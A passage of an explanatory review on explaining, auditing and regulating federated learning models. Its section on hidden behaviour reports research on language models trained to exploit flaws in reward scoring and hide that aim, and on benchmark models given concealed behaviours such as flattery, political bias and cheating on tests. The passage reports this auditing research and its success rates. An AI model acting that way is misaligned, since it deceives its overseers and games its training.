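| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.129 | 0.043 | 55.0% | 70.2% |
| Adult (census income) | 0.059 | 0.004 | 79.7% | 79.9% |
| German Credit (loans) | 0.072 | 0.012 | 31.5% | 72.5% |

Drift fell on every dataset, though hardly at all on CIFAR-10. The large gains in accuracy are suspicious because the alignment term changes only the surrogate, so the main model should predict about as well as it does with ordinary federated averaging. The baseline's 31.5% accuracy on German Credit, which has two possible answers, is also far worse than guessing, so something probably went wrong with that baseline.

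Wasif and colleagues tested whether the explanations still fit the model by revealing the highest-scoring parts of an input first and measuring the model's confidence as they added more. On MNIST, average confidence was 0.84 with xFedAlign and 0.74 with separate explanations, which suggests that xFedAlign picked out more useful pixels. On AG News, xFedAlign did slightly worse, at 0.735 against 0.748.

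It is less clear that alignment caused the improvement. In a separate MNIST experiment, turning off the alignment term raised drift only from 0.084 to 0.093, while turning off the noise raised it to 0.133. Wasif and colleagues suggest that a little noise smooths out local quirks. But the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, while the 128 scores in each MNIST profile add up to at most 1 and so average less than 0.01. Even after the server takes the median of eight profiles, much of the global profile may be noise.

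Wasif and colleagues take the median of the individual profiles, which they also want secure aggregation to hide. But ordinary secure aggregation gives the server only a sum, which isn't enough to calculate a median. The server could calculate an average instead, though a single dishonest participant could distort an average more easily than a median.

Greater agreement can also hide a real difference. If the model relies on growth measurements mainly for children, a children's hospital should get a different profile from the others. Pulling the hospital's surrogate towards the median would make its explanation more typical without changing how the model makes predictions for its patients.

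### What privacy noise does to an explanation

SHAP scores can reveal whether a particular record was in the training data, because a model often behaves slightly differently on examples it has seen. In *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems*, Gul and Homayounvala (2026) tested this with three simulated banks, 10,000 card transactions and a model that adds up the outputs of decision trees. When the model was trained on pooled data, an attacker who saw the SHAP scores guessed membership correctly 61.7% of the time, where chance is 50%. The attacker was right 51.6% of the time for the federated model, and 49.8% after Gul and Homayounvala added noise to the scores at a stated $\varepsilon$ of 1.2. With only 1,200 test cases, the last two figures are too close to chance to show that the noise helped.

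The noisy explanations kept eight of the ten most important features, and their rank correlation with the original scores was 0.79. Gul and Homayounvala also added noise to the model, at the same $\varepsilon$. This reduced its performance from 0.90 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing on their balanced data. Yet the explanations of this model still kept seven of the top ten features, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Keeping eight of the top ten features is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is still good.

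The noise would probably distort a single customer's explanation much more. Gul and Homayounvala limited each vector of 40 scores to a Euclidean norm of 0.8. If the scores are about equal, each is at most about 0.13, while noise scaled to that limit at an $\varepsilon$ of 1.2 has a standard deviation of about 0.9. Averaging over thousands of transactions can recover a general ranking of features, but it can't explain why the model flagged a particular payment. The results also come from a single run in which the banks had similar data.

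### Models that people can read directly

A developer can avoid some of these problems by training a model that is simple enough to read. Nanda, Balija and Sahoo (2025), in *FedNAMs*, use neural additive models, which have a separate small network for each feature and add up the results:

$$\text{score}=b+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_K(x_K)$$

The developer can plot each $f_i$ as a curve, such as one showing how the score changes with age. For the blood value, the curve would be the line $2x$. The developer could see from it, without any reference dataset, that moving from 4 to 5 adds 2 and moving from 7 to 5 subtracts 4. But the model can't represent effects that depend on a combination of features, such as a drug that is dangerous only for people with kidney disease.

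Each participant trains all the small networks on its own data, and the server combines the weights by federated averaging. Nanda and colleagues describe the resulting curve as the average of the participants' curves, but averaging the weights doesn't generally average the curves. Suppose one participant's network computes $\max(0,x)$ and another's computes $\max(0,-x)$. At $x=2$ the outputs are 2 and 0, which average to 1. But the weights are 1 and −1, which average to 0, so the combined network always outputs 0.

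The tests were small, with three participants and datasets of 1,025 heart patients, 1,599 wines and 150 irises. In the heart data, the predicted risk rose with age for some participants and fell or fluctuated for others. Each participant had data on so few patients that chance could explain much of the difference. Nanda and colleagues report a minimal loss of accuracy compared with ordinary networks, but give no accuracy figures.

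The comparison by Wasif and colleagues gives a better idea of how much accuracy a readable model can lose. It included a different readable model, whose last layer uses a small number of understandable features. With uneven data, this model reached 79.0% accuracy on census income, against 79.7% for ordinary federated averaging, but only 44.9% on handwritten digits, against 93.0%. A rival's implementation may understate a method's accuracy, but the pattern makes sense because a single pixel, unlike a column such as "age", means nothing on its own.

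Decision trees are another option. A tree asks a series of questions, such as whether the humidity in the kitchen is above 40%, and makes a prediction at the end. FEXT-DP, the method that Oliveira, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) present in *Towards Explainable Federated Learning*, trains trees across participants in four steps:

1. Each participant grows trees on its own data. It chooses each question partly at random, with better questions more likely to win.
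2. It sends the trees to the server, which tests every one and discards those below a minimum accuracy.
3. The server sends the remaining trees to everyone.
4. Each participant keeps either this set or its own, whichever predicts better.

The random choice is meant to provide differential privacy. The probability of choosing a question is proportional to $e^{\varepsilon\cdot\text{gain}/(2s)}$, where the gain measures how well the question separates the data, and $s$ is the most that one record can change the gain. If two questions have gains of 0.8 and 0.2 and $s$ is 1, the better one is chosen 95% of the time at $\varepsilon=10$, but only 50.1% of the time at $\varepsilon=0.01$. The protection is incomplete because the possible cut-offs are values from the participant's own records. A humidity cut-off of 41.37%, for example, may be someone's actual measurement.

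Oliveira and colleagues tested FEXT-DP on 19,735 records of household energy use, divided among 20 simulated participants. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, the prediction error was 1.18% higher than without noise. With weaker noise, the error fell to about 5,250, compared with about 6,000 for a neural network trained by federated averaging, so FEXT-DP's trees were no less accurate than the network on this problem.

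The noise affected the explanations more. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, the humidity in one room was no longer the most important feature, and importance was spread more evenly over all features. In one prediction, the outdoor temperature went from being one of the leading features to one of the 13 least important. Temperatures and humidities in neighbouring rooms probably rise and fall together, so trees can use different ones and predict almost equally well. Oliveira and colleagues also needed SHAP to summarise their trees, because a person can follow one tree but a large collection of them is hardly more readable than a neural network.

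Fuzzy rules are closer to ordinary language. One rule might be that if blood pressure is high and the patient is old, the risk is high. "High" is a matter of degree, so a pressure of 150 might count as 0.7 high. In *Federated Learning Inspired Fuzzy Systems*, Lim, It and colleagues (2025) propose updating such rules across participants in a way similar to federated learning, but conclude that the size of any benefit still needs investigation. So they do not measure how much accuracy the rules would lose or how large a problem they could handle. Combining the rules could also create new ambiguity. If "high" starts at 140 in one hospital and 160 in another, an average of 150 is easy to read but matches neither hospital's meaning.

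Even an easily understood rule doesn't show which data produced it. A FEXT-DP tree comes from a single participant, so a server that recorded the sender could trace a strange question in the tree to one household. A curve in a FedNAMs model combines updates from several participants, so the developer would need the individual updates to trace a strange curve to its source.

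## What can be learned from the finished model alone?

Once training ends, the developer of a federated model can study it without help from the participants. They can run the model on any input, record which neurons become active, and compare the model with its version from before training. The private data shaped the weights, so the weights must contain some information about the data. That information is hard to extract because a single weight or neuron rarely means much on its own.

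### Splitting a model's activity into features

One neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to divide a model's activity into features with one meaning each. It takes the activations (the outputs of a layer's neurons), turns them into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

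$$f=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ stands for the activations, $f$ for the features and $\hat x$ for the rebuilt activations. In the simplest version, $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\alpha\sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term penalises poor rebuilding, and the second penalises the use of many features. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

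Suppose a layer of a medical model has two neurons, and a report produces the activations (3, 4). The autoencoder has three features: "fever" adds (1, 0), "fracture" adds (0, 1) and "child" adds (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activations exactly from 3 units of fever and 4 of fracture, or from 5 units of child. The second has the lower penalty, 5 rather than 7, so the autoencoder would represent the report as being about a child.

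That answer depends on the text used to train the autoencoder. If no report in that text had mentioned children, nothing in training would have led the autoencoder to learn a feature for them, and it would have represented the same activity as fever plus fracture.

Developers still need data to train a sparse autoencoder, because they have to run the model on a large amount of text to collect activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used the Pile, a public collection of mostly web text, and trained on 5 to 50 million sets of activations. Developers then need text again to label the features, usually by reading the examples that activate each one most strongly. In a federation, the text for both steps would have to be public or synthetic.

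### Does public text find the right features?

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports a direct test of this. The researchers trained two autoencoders on the same small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on 400 million tokens, but one used text from the Pile and the other a million conversations with chatbots. They then looked for the features behind the model's refusals of harmful requests. They knew roughly what to look for because they had already measured how the model's average activations differ between harmful and harmless requests.

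One feature from the chat autoencoder captured this difference better than 32 features from the Pile autoencoder. The chat autoencoder's top feature became active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The Pile autoencoder's top feature had no obvious connection with refusals, and its second was often active on line breaks in text about chemistry. The choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. An autoencoder trained on chats run through an earlier version of the model, which had not learned to be a chatbot, did better than one trained on the Pile run through the chat model.

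The experiment used one small model and one autoencoder per collection, so the size of the gap may differ in other settings. But the likely reason for it applies widely, because an autoencoder has a limited number of features and won't learn one for something that its training text rarely contains. A developer who studies a hospital model with web text could therefore miss the features that the hospitals' data created, which are the ones they want to find. The usual quality measures may not reveal the problem. On chats, the Pile autoencoder still accounted for 75% of the variation in the activations, compared with 81% for the chat autoencoder.

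Features can also fail to carry over from one kind of text to another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tested features that indicate whether a question is answerable and found that they transferred inconsistently to new domains.

Even with the right text, training an autoencoder doesn't produce a unique set of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. With 131,000 features, only 30% were shared between runs. They conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up a model's activity, not a complete list of what the model uses. More data makes the features somewhat more consistent. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an autoencoder can rebuild activations well after training on far less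 data than researchers commonly use, but finding the same features again takes more data.

### Letting the model supply the text

A language model can generate its own text, which might suit it better than a public collection. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) gave models only a start-of-text marker and let them generate about 100 million tokens. The researchers trained autoencoders on this text and compared them with ones trained on other text.

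The results were mixed. With text written by Pythia 2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion weights, 29% of the autoencoder's features recurred when the random start changed, compared with 13% to 22% for three collections of instructions. But the self-written text usually gave less repeatable features than ordinary web text. On a different test, in which a simple classifier used the autoencoder's output to sort sentences and reviews, the self-written text did better in 12 of 18 comparisons.

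The generated texts had too little variety. Those from Llama 3.1 8B began with only about 10% of the tokens in its vocabulary. Cho and colleagues suggest using more varied starting points. They didn't check whether people could understand individual features.

With this approach, developers of a federated keyboard model wouldn't have to guess what people type. It would work less well for rare material, which the model would seldom write unprompted, and a model that only classifies scans can't produce scans to study.

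### Features in a federated model

*Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* applied these tools to small image classifiers trained by federated averaging across ten participants. The global model reached 68.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the participants had similar data, but only 43.1% when each had a very different mix of classes. In the second case, it recognised no cats or deer.

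After averaging, the model still held most of the useful information the participants had learned about cats, but its last layer, which turns the model's features into an answer, failed to use it. When the researchers kept the inner layers fixed and trained a new last layer, accuracy rose to 64.7%. Adjusting the old last layer with just 200 balanced images brought accuracy to 53.3%.

The researchers also trained one autoencoder jointly on the even-data and uneven-data models. Of its 2,048 features, 2,021 were active in both models. When the researchers translated the uneven-data model's activity into the even-data model's format, the even-data model's last layer classified 59% of the images correctly, compared with 64% when that model's own activity went through the autoencoder.

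Another piece of evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers isolated a small part of the network for each class, and the part for cats classified 100% of cat images correctly, while the whole model classified none of them correctly. But this score counts only images of cats, so a network that answered "cat" to every image would also get 100%.

This diagnosis is useful because it suggests a simple repair rather than a search for bad data. However, the analysis relied on data that a federation would hide. The new last layer was trained on the full training set, and the comparison model was trained on evenly spread data. A developer might find 200 public photos of animals, but 200 suitable scans of a rare tumour would be much harder to get. The tests also did not show whether the results hold for language models or for federations with privacy protections.

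### Comparing the model before and after training

Federations often start from a public model, which gives the developer a "before" and an "after" to compare. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how much such a comparison can reveal when the added training covers one narrow subject. Their method never looks at the training data:

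1. Run both models on 10,000 ordinary web texts that have nothing to do with the added training.
2. Record the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens of each text, and subtract the old model's from the new model's.
3. Average the differences over all the texts, separately for each position.
4. Convert the averages into words. One way is to insert an average into a prompt made of repeated words, so that the model outputs the words it most resembles.
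5. Add a multiple of the average to the new model's activations while it answers everyday requests, which exaggerates whatever the training changed.

Averaging the differences removes what is particular to each text. If three texts give (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −1), the average is (2, 0), the change that occurs whatever the text is about.

One of their test models had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, a kind of hidden trait that people can't find by reading the training data carefully. The average difference produced the word "cat". When they amplified it, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a reply about coffee for cat lovers. In this case, the weights were more informative than the data would have been.

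Minder and colleagues tested 33 models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. Most had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and others gave dangerous advice or kept a word secret. An AI agent received the results of the comparison, could ask the models five questions, and identified the general subject of the training for 91% of them. The best agent without the comparison could ask 50 questions and identified the subject for 39%. Details were harder to recover. The agent received high grades for 30% of the models with the comparison, against 1% without it. A language model assigned the grades, though other graders largely agreed with it.

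Most of this signal disappears when the training data is less uniform. Minder and colleagues mixed web text into the 40,000 synthetic documents used to teach a false fact. Adding only 4,000 web texts made the traces much weaker, and with equal amounts of each, the agents could no longer reliably name the subject. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace, and adapting models to biomedical, food or satellite images left faint traces. The traces probably arise because, when every training example shares a theme, the model can improve its predictions by always favouring that theme.

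None of the 33 models came from a federation. A keyboard model learns from millions of people who write about many subjects, so comparing it with its starting point would probably reveal little beyond an informal style. Training only on pathology reports might leave a clearer trace, but the developer would already know the subject. Comparing a single hospital's model with the one it received at the start of the round looks more promising, since one hospital's data are narrower than the federation's. This comparison requires the hospital's individual update, which secure aggregation hides.

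### Working back from the weights to the data

A more ambitious goal is to find text that could have produced the change in the weights. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, don't try to write such text from nothing. Their method, SELECT, searches a public collection for documents that would have pushed the starting model towards the finished one. If $\theta_0$ and $\theta_f$ are the weights before and after training, a document $x$ gets the score

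$$-\nabla \ell(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta_f-\theta_0)$$

The minus sign is there because training moves the weights against the gradient. SELECT adds documents one at a time and considers their combined effect, because the documents with the highest individual scores tend to be alike and work badly as a set. Suppose training changed two weights by (4, 4). Documents A and B would each push the weights by (3, 0), and document C by (0, 2). A and B score 12 each and C scores 8, but A and B together push only the first weight. A and C together push by (3, 2), which is much closer to the direction of the actual change.

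To test the choices, Morris and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the starting model on 1,000 selected documents. The first three rows below show accuracy in classifying texts, using Wikipedia passages that the finished model had labelled. The last shows perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better:

| Task | Random documents | SELECT | The real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
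| News topics (AG News) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopedia categories (DBpedia) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| Predicting web text (Llama 3.2 3B) | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |

The selected documents work well as substitute training data, but they barely resemble the real data. On a measure of distance in meaning, random documents were 1.11 from the AG News training set and the selected ones 1.07. Real training examples would have scored about 0.69. For the Llama model, selection reduced the distance only from 1.331 to 1.329. A developer who read the selected Wikipedia passages would learn very little about the content of the news articles.

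The results also depend on which collection is searched. For AG News, accuracy was 79% when the candidates were Wikipedia passages but 36% when they were film reviews. SELECT did get closer to the real data when Morris and colleagues hid some of the real training examples among the candidates, and it improved as the share of real examples grew. In a federation, those examples should never be in a public collection, so finding them there would itself be a privacy problem.

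Unlike the outsiders in this experiment, a federated server can save the real global model after every round, even with secure aggregation. Morris and colleagues had only the first and last versions of each model and had to estimate the stages between them by drawing a straight line from one to the other. They tested no federated models, so whether using these saved models would improve the search is an open question.

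### Searching for hidden behaviour

Developers may care more about discovering a harmful behaviour that the data caused than about recovering the data. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether such a behaviour could be discovered. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers during training, and to conceal that aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

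The three teams that found the hidden objective could examine the weights and search the training data, while the fourth team could only send the model messages. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts meant to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. Only the data search would be impossible in a federation, but the other two methods are also more useful when a team can check its suspicions against the data.

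Four teams are too few to show how much access to the weights and training data mattered. Even if access made no difference, there was a one-in-four chance that the one team to fail would be the team without the data. That team also lacked the weights, so its failure doesn't show which of the two it needed. No team worked under a federated developer's conditions, with the weights but without the data.

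*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark, comes closer to those conditions. It contains 56 models, whereas earlier work had provided only a handful for testing auditing tools. A model with 70 billion weights was given one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. There are four models for each behaviour, combining two ways to teach it with two ways to train the model not to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, without seeing the training data. It could make ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as a success.

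| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model that starts many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that chooses the first words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

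The three best tools need no access to the weights. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in some cases. With one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone, 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, and 15 of 16 by having the model continue raw texts. The autoencoder helped because its features pointed to AI policy. In another case, it found features for the format of programming problems, but the agent still didn't discover that the model was cheating on programming tests.

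Success also depended heavily on the training data. Models trained on documents describing their behaviour were the easiest to investigate, with an average success rate of 51.3% under the weaker training against confession. Models trained on example conversations, with the stronger training against confession, averaged 22.2%. Private messages and medical notes are more like the example conversations, since they show how people write and what doctors decide but don't describe the model trained on them.

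These rates may understate what a developer could achieve now. Sheshadri and colleagues used a fairly small model as the agent and expect stronger ones to use the tools better. They also used the first version of Petri, while Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a second version with 70 more scenarios. But the benchmark is easier than real life in one respect, because its creators taught each behaviour deliberately with narrow training. A fault that arose gradually from thousands of hospitals' records could be harder to detect. Finding a fault also doesn't reveal which records caused it.

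### If the developer can recover the data, so can others

One of the benchmark's models gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. When the agent had this model write the user's side of a conversation, the model wrote messages from users who claimed to be from Anthropic, much like the users in its training data. With that clue, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another. If the same method worked on a model trained on patients' messages, it might produce something close to a real patient's message.

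Differential privacy sets a limit on this. Anything that a developer computes from a model's weights has the same guarantee as the model, for the same reason that images from a private generator do. Suppose someone wants to know whether a certain patient's record was in the training data, and starts with even odds. If we ignore $\delta$, the chance of a correct answer is at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

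For $\varepsilon=1$, the highest possible accuracy is 73%, whatever the method. The formula also implies that the better a method is at recovering individual records, the weaker the privacy protection must have been. If a method is right 90% of the time, $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\ln 9$, or about 2.2.

The privacy guarantee is weaker for patterns shared by many people. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 for each patient, the combined limit for ten patients is 10, which hides very little about them as a group. A faulty scanner that affected hundreds of patients could therefore leave a clear trace in the weights without violating the guarantee for any one of them. The hospital that owns the scanner might still object to others finding out about the fault.

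Without differential privacy, nothing guarantees that these methods will reveal only general patterns. Morris and colleagues advise companies to be cautious about publishing a model's weights. In ordinary federated averaging, the participants receive the weights too, so a hospital could use the same methods as the developer to study what the other hospitals contributed.

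## How can regulators and outside auditors check such a model?

Developers who use federated learning cannot give a regulator their training data, as developers of ordinary models can, because they don't hold it. The European Union's AI Act still makes them responsible for the quality of that data. Its strictest data rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include many uses of AI in healthcare and critical infrastructure.

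### What the law requires

The current rules on the European Commission's *Article 10* page require training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system. Developers must examine the data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, or lead to illegal discrimination, and take measures against those biases.

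Article 10 does not state that the developer must hold the data or read them. But some of its tasks are much easier for someone who can see all the data together:

| Task under Article 10 | Who could do it in a hospital federation |
|---|---|
| Establish where the data came from and why someone first collected them | Each hospital, for its own records |
| Label, clean and otherwise prepare the data | Each hospital, following the developer's instructions |
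| Assess whether there are enough suitable data | The developer, using counts from the hospitals |
| Examine the data for bias | Each hospital for its own patients, and the developer using combined statistics |
| Identify gaps and shortcomings | Each hospital for its own records, but nobody can inspect the whole |

One provision that suits federations allows a combination of datasets to meet the quality criteria even if the individual datasets don't. Suppose three hospitals have 100, 100 and 200 patients, of whom 90, 20 and 40 are over 65. The first hospital's patients are unusually old, but across the federation 150 of 400 patients, or 37.5%, are over 65. If that matches the patients the model will serve, the combined data are representative by age. Secure aggregation could give the developer the total without revealing each hospital's count. However, if 30 of the older patients had visited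 two of the hospitals, the total would count them twice, and the true share would be 120 of 370, or about 32%.

Checking a model for discrimination may require sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity. The Act allows the use of such data under safeguards, one of which, according to *AI Act Documents*, is that no other party may receive or access it. A federation can meet this condition because each hospital can compare error rates between ethnic groups itself and send only totals.

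None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Parliament (2026) says the delay allows time for the necessary standards and support measures. Stand-alone high-risk systems must now comply from 2 December 2027, and AI that serves as a safety component in an already regulated product must comply from 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the amendments also widen the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias.

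Developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, have a separate duty that the amendments did not postpone. They must publish a summary of the training content, as *Worldwide Federated Training of Language Models* (2024) notes. Dipshan reports in *‘General Purpose’ AI Providers Must Now Comply With EU AI Act* that the rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and that models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If a model like FlexOlmo had real private data owners, its developer could describe the public text but would have to rely on the owners to describe the rest. If a newspaper described its data as published articles, the developer couldn't check whether they also included readers' letters.

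### Who has to examine the data?

The AI Act makes one party, the "provider", responsible for a system's compliance. *Federated Learning and AI Regulation in the European Union* (Woisetschläger, Mertel and colleagues, 2024) argues that this fits federated learning badly, because the server controls the model while the participants control the data. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, several organisations can share responsibility as joint controllers, but the AI Act has no joint providers. Taken literally, the Act's definition of a provider could cover the server's operator and every participant. The paper concludes that only the server's operator should count as the provider, because the Act concerns the design of the system as a whole.

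The operator would then be responsible for data that it can't see. Woisetschläger and colleagues therefore propose contracts that oblige participants to report on their data. They also call for technical checks when a participant collects the data, while it prepares the data, and immediately before training. Otherwise, someone could approve a clean dataset and later train on an altered one.

If such a contract gives the hospitals detailed instructions for handling the data, the operator may count as the data's controller under the GDPR, and the hospitals as processors acting on its behalf. A developer that chose federated learning partly to avoid handling patients' records could then become legally responsible for them.

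Woisetschläger and colleagues see practically no room for sharing responsibility when the participants are phones, since each phone has few examples and takes part only briefly. They recommend isolating the training software on the phone as far as possible so that the owner can't interfere with it. Hospitals could take on part of the responsibility and might be able to reuse existing procedures, such as those for keeping medical records. This is the researchers' interpretation of the Act, not a ruling.

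### Does federated learning make compliance easier or harder?

Without federated learning, much of the best data would never reach a model. Hospitals that refuse to send records elsewhere may agree to train a model on them on site, and a model that learns from more hospitals is more likely to represent the patients it will serve. *Federated Learning* (Bürgler, 2025) adds that pooling can lower the quality of data. Developers who pool personal data may anonymise it first, which tends to make it less accurate and less representative. A hospital can train on the original records, and its staff know them best. If a label looks wrong, they can open the patient's file or ask the doctor who wrote it, which the owner of an anonymised collection cannot do.

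The Act's recitals, introductory passages that guide its interpretation, offer some support for this view. Bürgler quotes one that approves of technology that "permits algorithms to be brought to the data". Under another, *Recital 67* (Mishcon de Reya), the requirement for complete and error-free data should not affect the use of privacy-preserving techniques. Under a third, *Recital 122* (Mishcon de Reya), regulators should presume that a developer has met the relevant part of Article 10 if the data reflect the setting where people will use the system. This helps hospitals that train a model for their own use. According to AI World's *EU AI development as a federated design problem* (2026), Woisetschläger and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that federated learning directly addresses the Act's data governance requirements.

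Local checks can miss inconsistencies between datasets. One hospital might include the surrounding swelling in its outline of a tumour, while another leaves it out. Each hospital's labels are consistent, so its own staff will find nothing wrong, but the model learns from contradictory examples. Someone with both sets of labelled scans could notice the difference in minutes.

This is the main concern about data quality in *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, and Spain's data protection agency. The paper, which is not an official policy position, lists clear benefits: less personal data changes hands, data holders keep better control, and a single breach is unlikely to expose everything. But nobody can compare one source with another or check the training data as a whole, and it may be hard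 to judge whether a source is credible. The paper suggests three substitutes:

- The server can ask for statistics about each participant's data. A technique called private set intersection can also find records that two datasets have in common without either side revealing the rest, which would solve the problem of patients who count twice.
- The server can add one participant's model to the global model and test whether the result improves.
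- The server can measure how far a participant's weights move during training.

These substitutes have serious weaknesses. The paper treats statistical similarity between participants as a sign of quality, which again counts against unusual hospitals and would make ten hospitals with the same fault look good. Large movements of the weights are also hard to interpret. Some researchers associate them with good data when participants' data are alike, while others find that the opposite may hold when the data are uneven. The second and third checks also need each participant's separate model, but the same paper recommends secure aggregation, which hides it. A federation could use secure aggregation and still run these checks only if they ran somewhere the operator can't look, such as a trusted execution environment.

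Most of the benefits of federated learning concern the GDPR and most of the objections concern Article 10 of the AI Act, so a federation can make it easier to comply with one law and harder to comply with the other. *Federated Learning Priorities Under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (Woisetschläger, Erben and colleagues, 2024), which was based on a late draft of the Act, describes federated learning as promising overall but acknowledges that it "cannot easily comply" with the rules on data governance. The objections are much more serious for phones than for hospitals, because nobody can expect phone owners to check the training examples on their devices.

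### A brain-tumour model from 71 sites

A large medical federation shows how extensive local checks can be. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, on MRI scans. The project used data from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. Of these sites, 49 trained the model together, 16 had contributed to an existing public dataset, and six provided data only for testing.

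Labelling was the hardest part to standardise, because experts have to outline three overlapping regions of each tumour by hand. The coordinators sent every site a detailed protocol with example images and common mistakes, and held interactive training sessions. They also supplied software for preparing the scans:

1. The site selects patients who have all four required types of MRI scan.
2. The software converts the files to a common format, which removes the patient's details.
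3. It aligns the scans with a standard map of the brain and removes the skull, face and other tissue from the images.
4. Up to three existing models draft outlines of the tumour.
5. Experts at the site correct and approve the outlines.

In a survey after training, 96% of the sites called the documentation on preparing data essential and thought the labels could have been inconsistent without it. The draft labels should also have made the final labels more consistent, but they could have introduced shared errors. If experts at many sites accepted the same mistake in a draft, comparing the sites would not reveal it.

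Each site kept back a fifth of its patients for testing. After each round, the coordinators could see how well the global model's outlines matched the site's own, as measured by the Dice score:

$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

Here $A$ is the region the model marks and $B$ is the region the site's experts marked. A score of 1 means the regions match exactly, and 0 means they don't overlap.

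The coordinators used these scores to find errors in the labels. Errors that strongly affected the overall score showed up during training, and the sites could correct them. Subtler errors showed up only afterwards, when the coordinators looked for sites with unusually low scores. At Site 48, which had 46 patients, the scores for all three tumour regions were well below average and fluctuated from round to round. The site had shared a small sample of its data, and some of the scans in it were wrongly labelled.

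An auditor can't tell from a low score whether the model or the site's label is wrong. Suppose a tumour covers 100 points of a scan and the model marks exactly those points. The site's label also covers 100 points, but only 40 of them are in the tumour. The Dice score is $2\cdot 40/200=0.4$, even though the model marked the scan correctly. If many sites make the same labelling mistake, the model may learn it and score well at all of them.

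Pati and colleagues call their federation robust to such faults because the global model kept improving. But Site 48 had less than 1% of the patients, so its errors could hardly have done much damage. They acknowledge they don't know how much better the model would have been without the bad labels. They also cite an earlier study in which neuroradiologists, on average, preferred a model's outlines to the expert labels for the same scans. A model can therefore tolerate some errors in its training data, but nobody has established how many.

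At the six sites that had not helped train it, the finished model's Dice scores were between 15% and 27% higher than those of the public model it started from. But it was not significantly better on a central set of test scans than an intermediate version, even though it was trained on 6,314 patients rather than 2,471. One likely reason is that the intermediate version already differed from experts no more than they differed from one another. Pati and colleagues still concluded that future federations need a way to measure the quantity and quality of what each site contributes.

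The coordinators had no automated way to assess the quality of a site's data. They inspected the scores by hand and relied on a network of sites they knew and trusted. These arrangements would not have proved to an outsider that an expert had approved each outline, or that a site had reported its test scores honestly. Pati and colleagues recommend software at each site that warns staff when scores fall too low, so they can look at the failures themselves.

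The case also complicates one of the remedies that Bürgler considers for Article 10. In agnostic federated learning, the server minimizes the error on the worst-served group of participants instead of the average error. If three equally large hospitals have error rates of 5%, 5% and 32%, the average is 14%. The server would instead choose a model with error rates of 15%, 15% and 18%, although its average is 16%. This is fairer if the third hospital's patients are unusual, but if its labels are wrong, as at Site 48, the method makes the model worse for everyone else to reproduce the wrong labels.

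### Checks that require less trust

An outside auditor can test the finished model, as the four teams in the auditing experiment did. To check the training data, the auditor can start with documentation from each site that covers, for example, who labelled the images, which patients the site left out and what errors its staff found.

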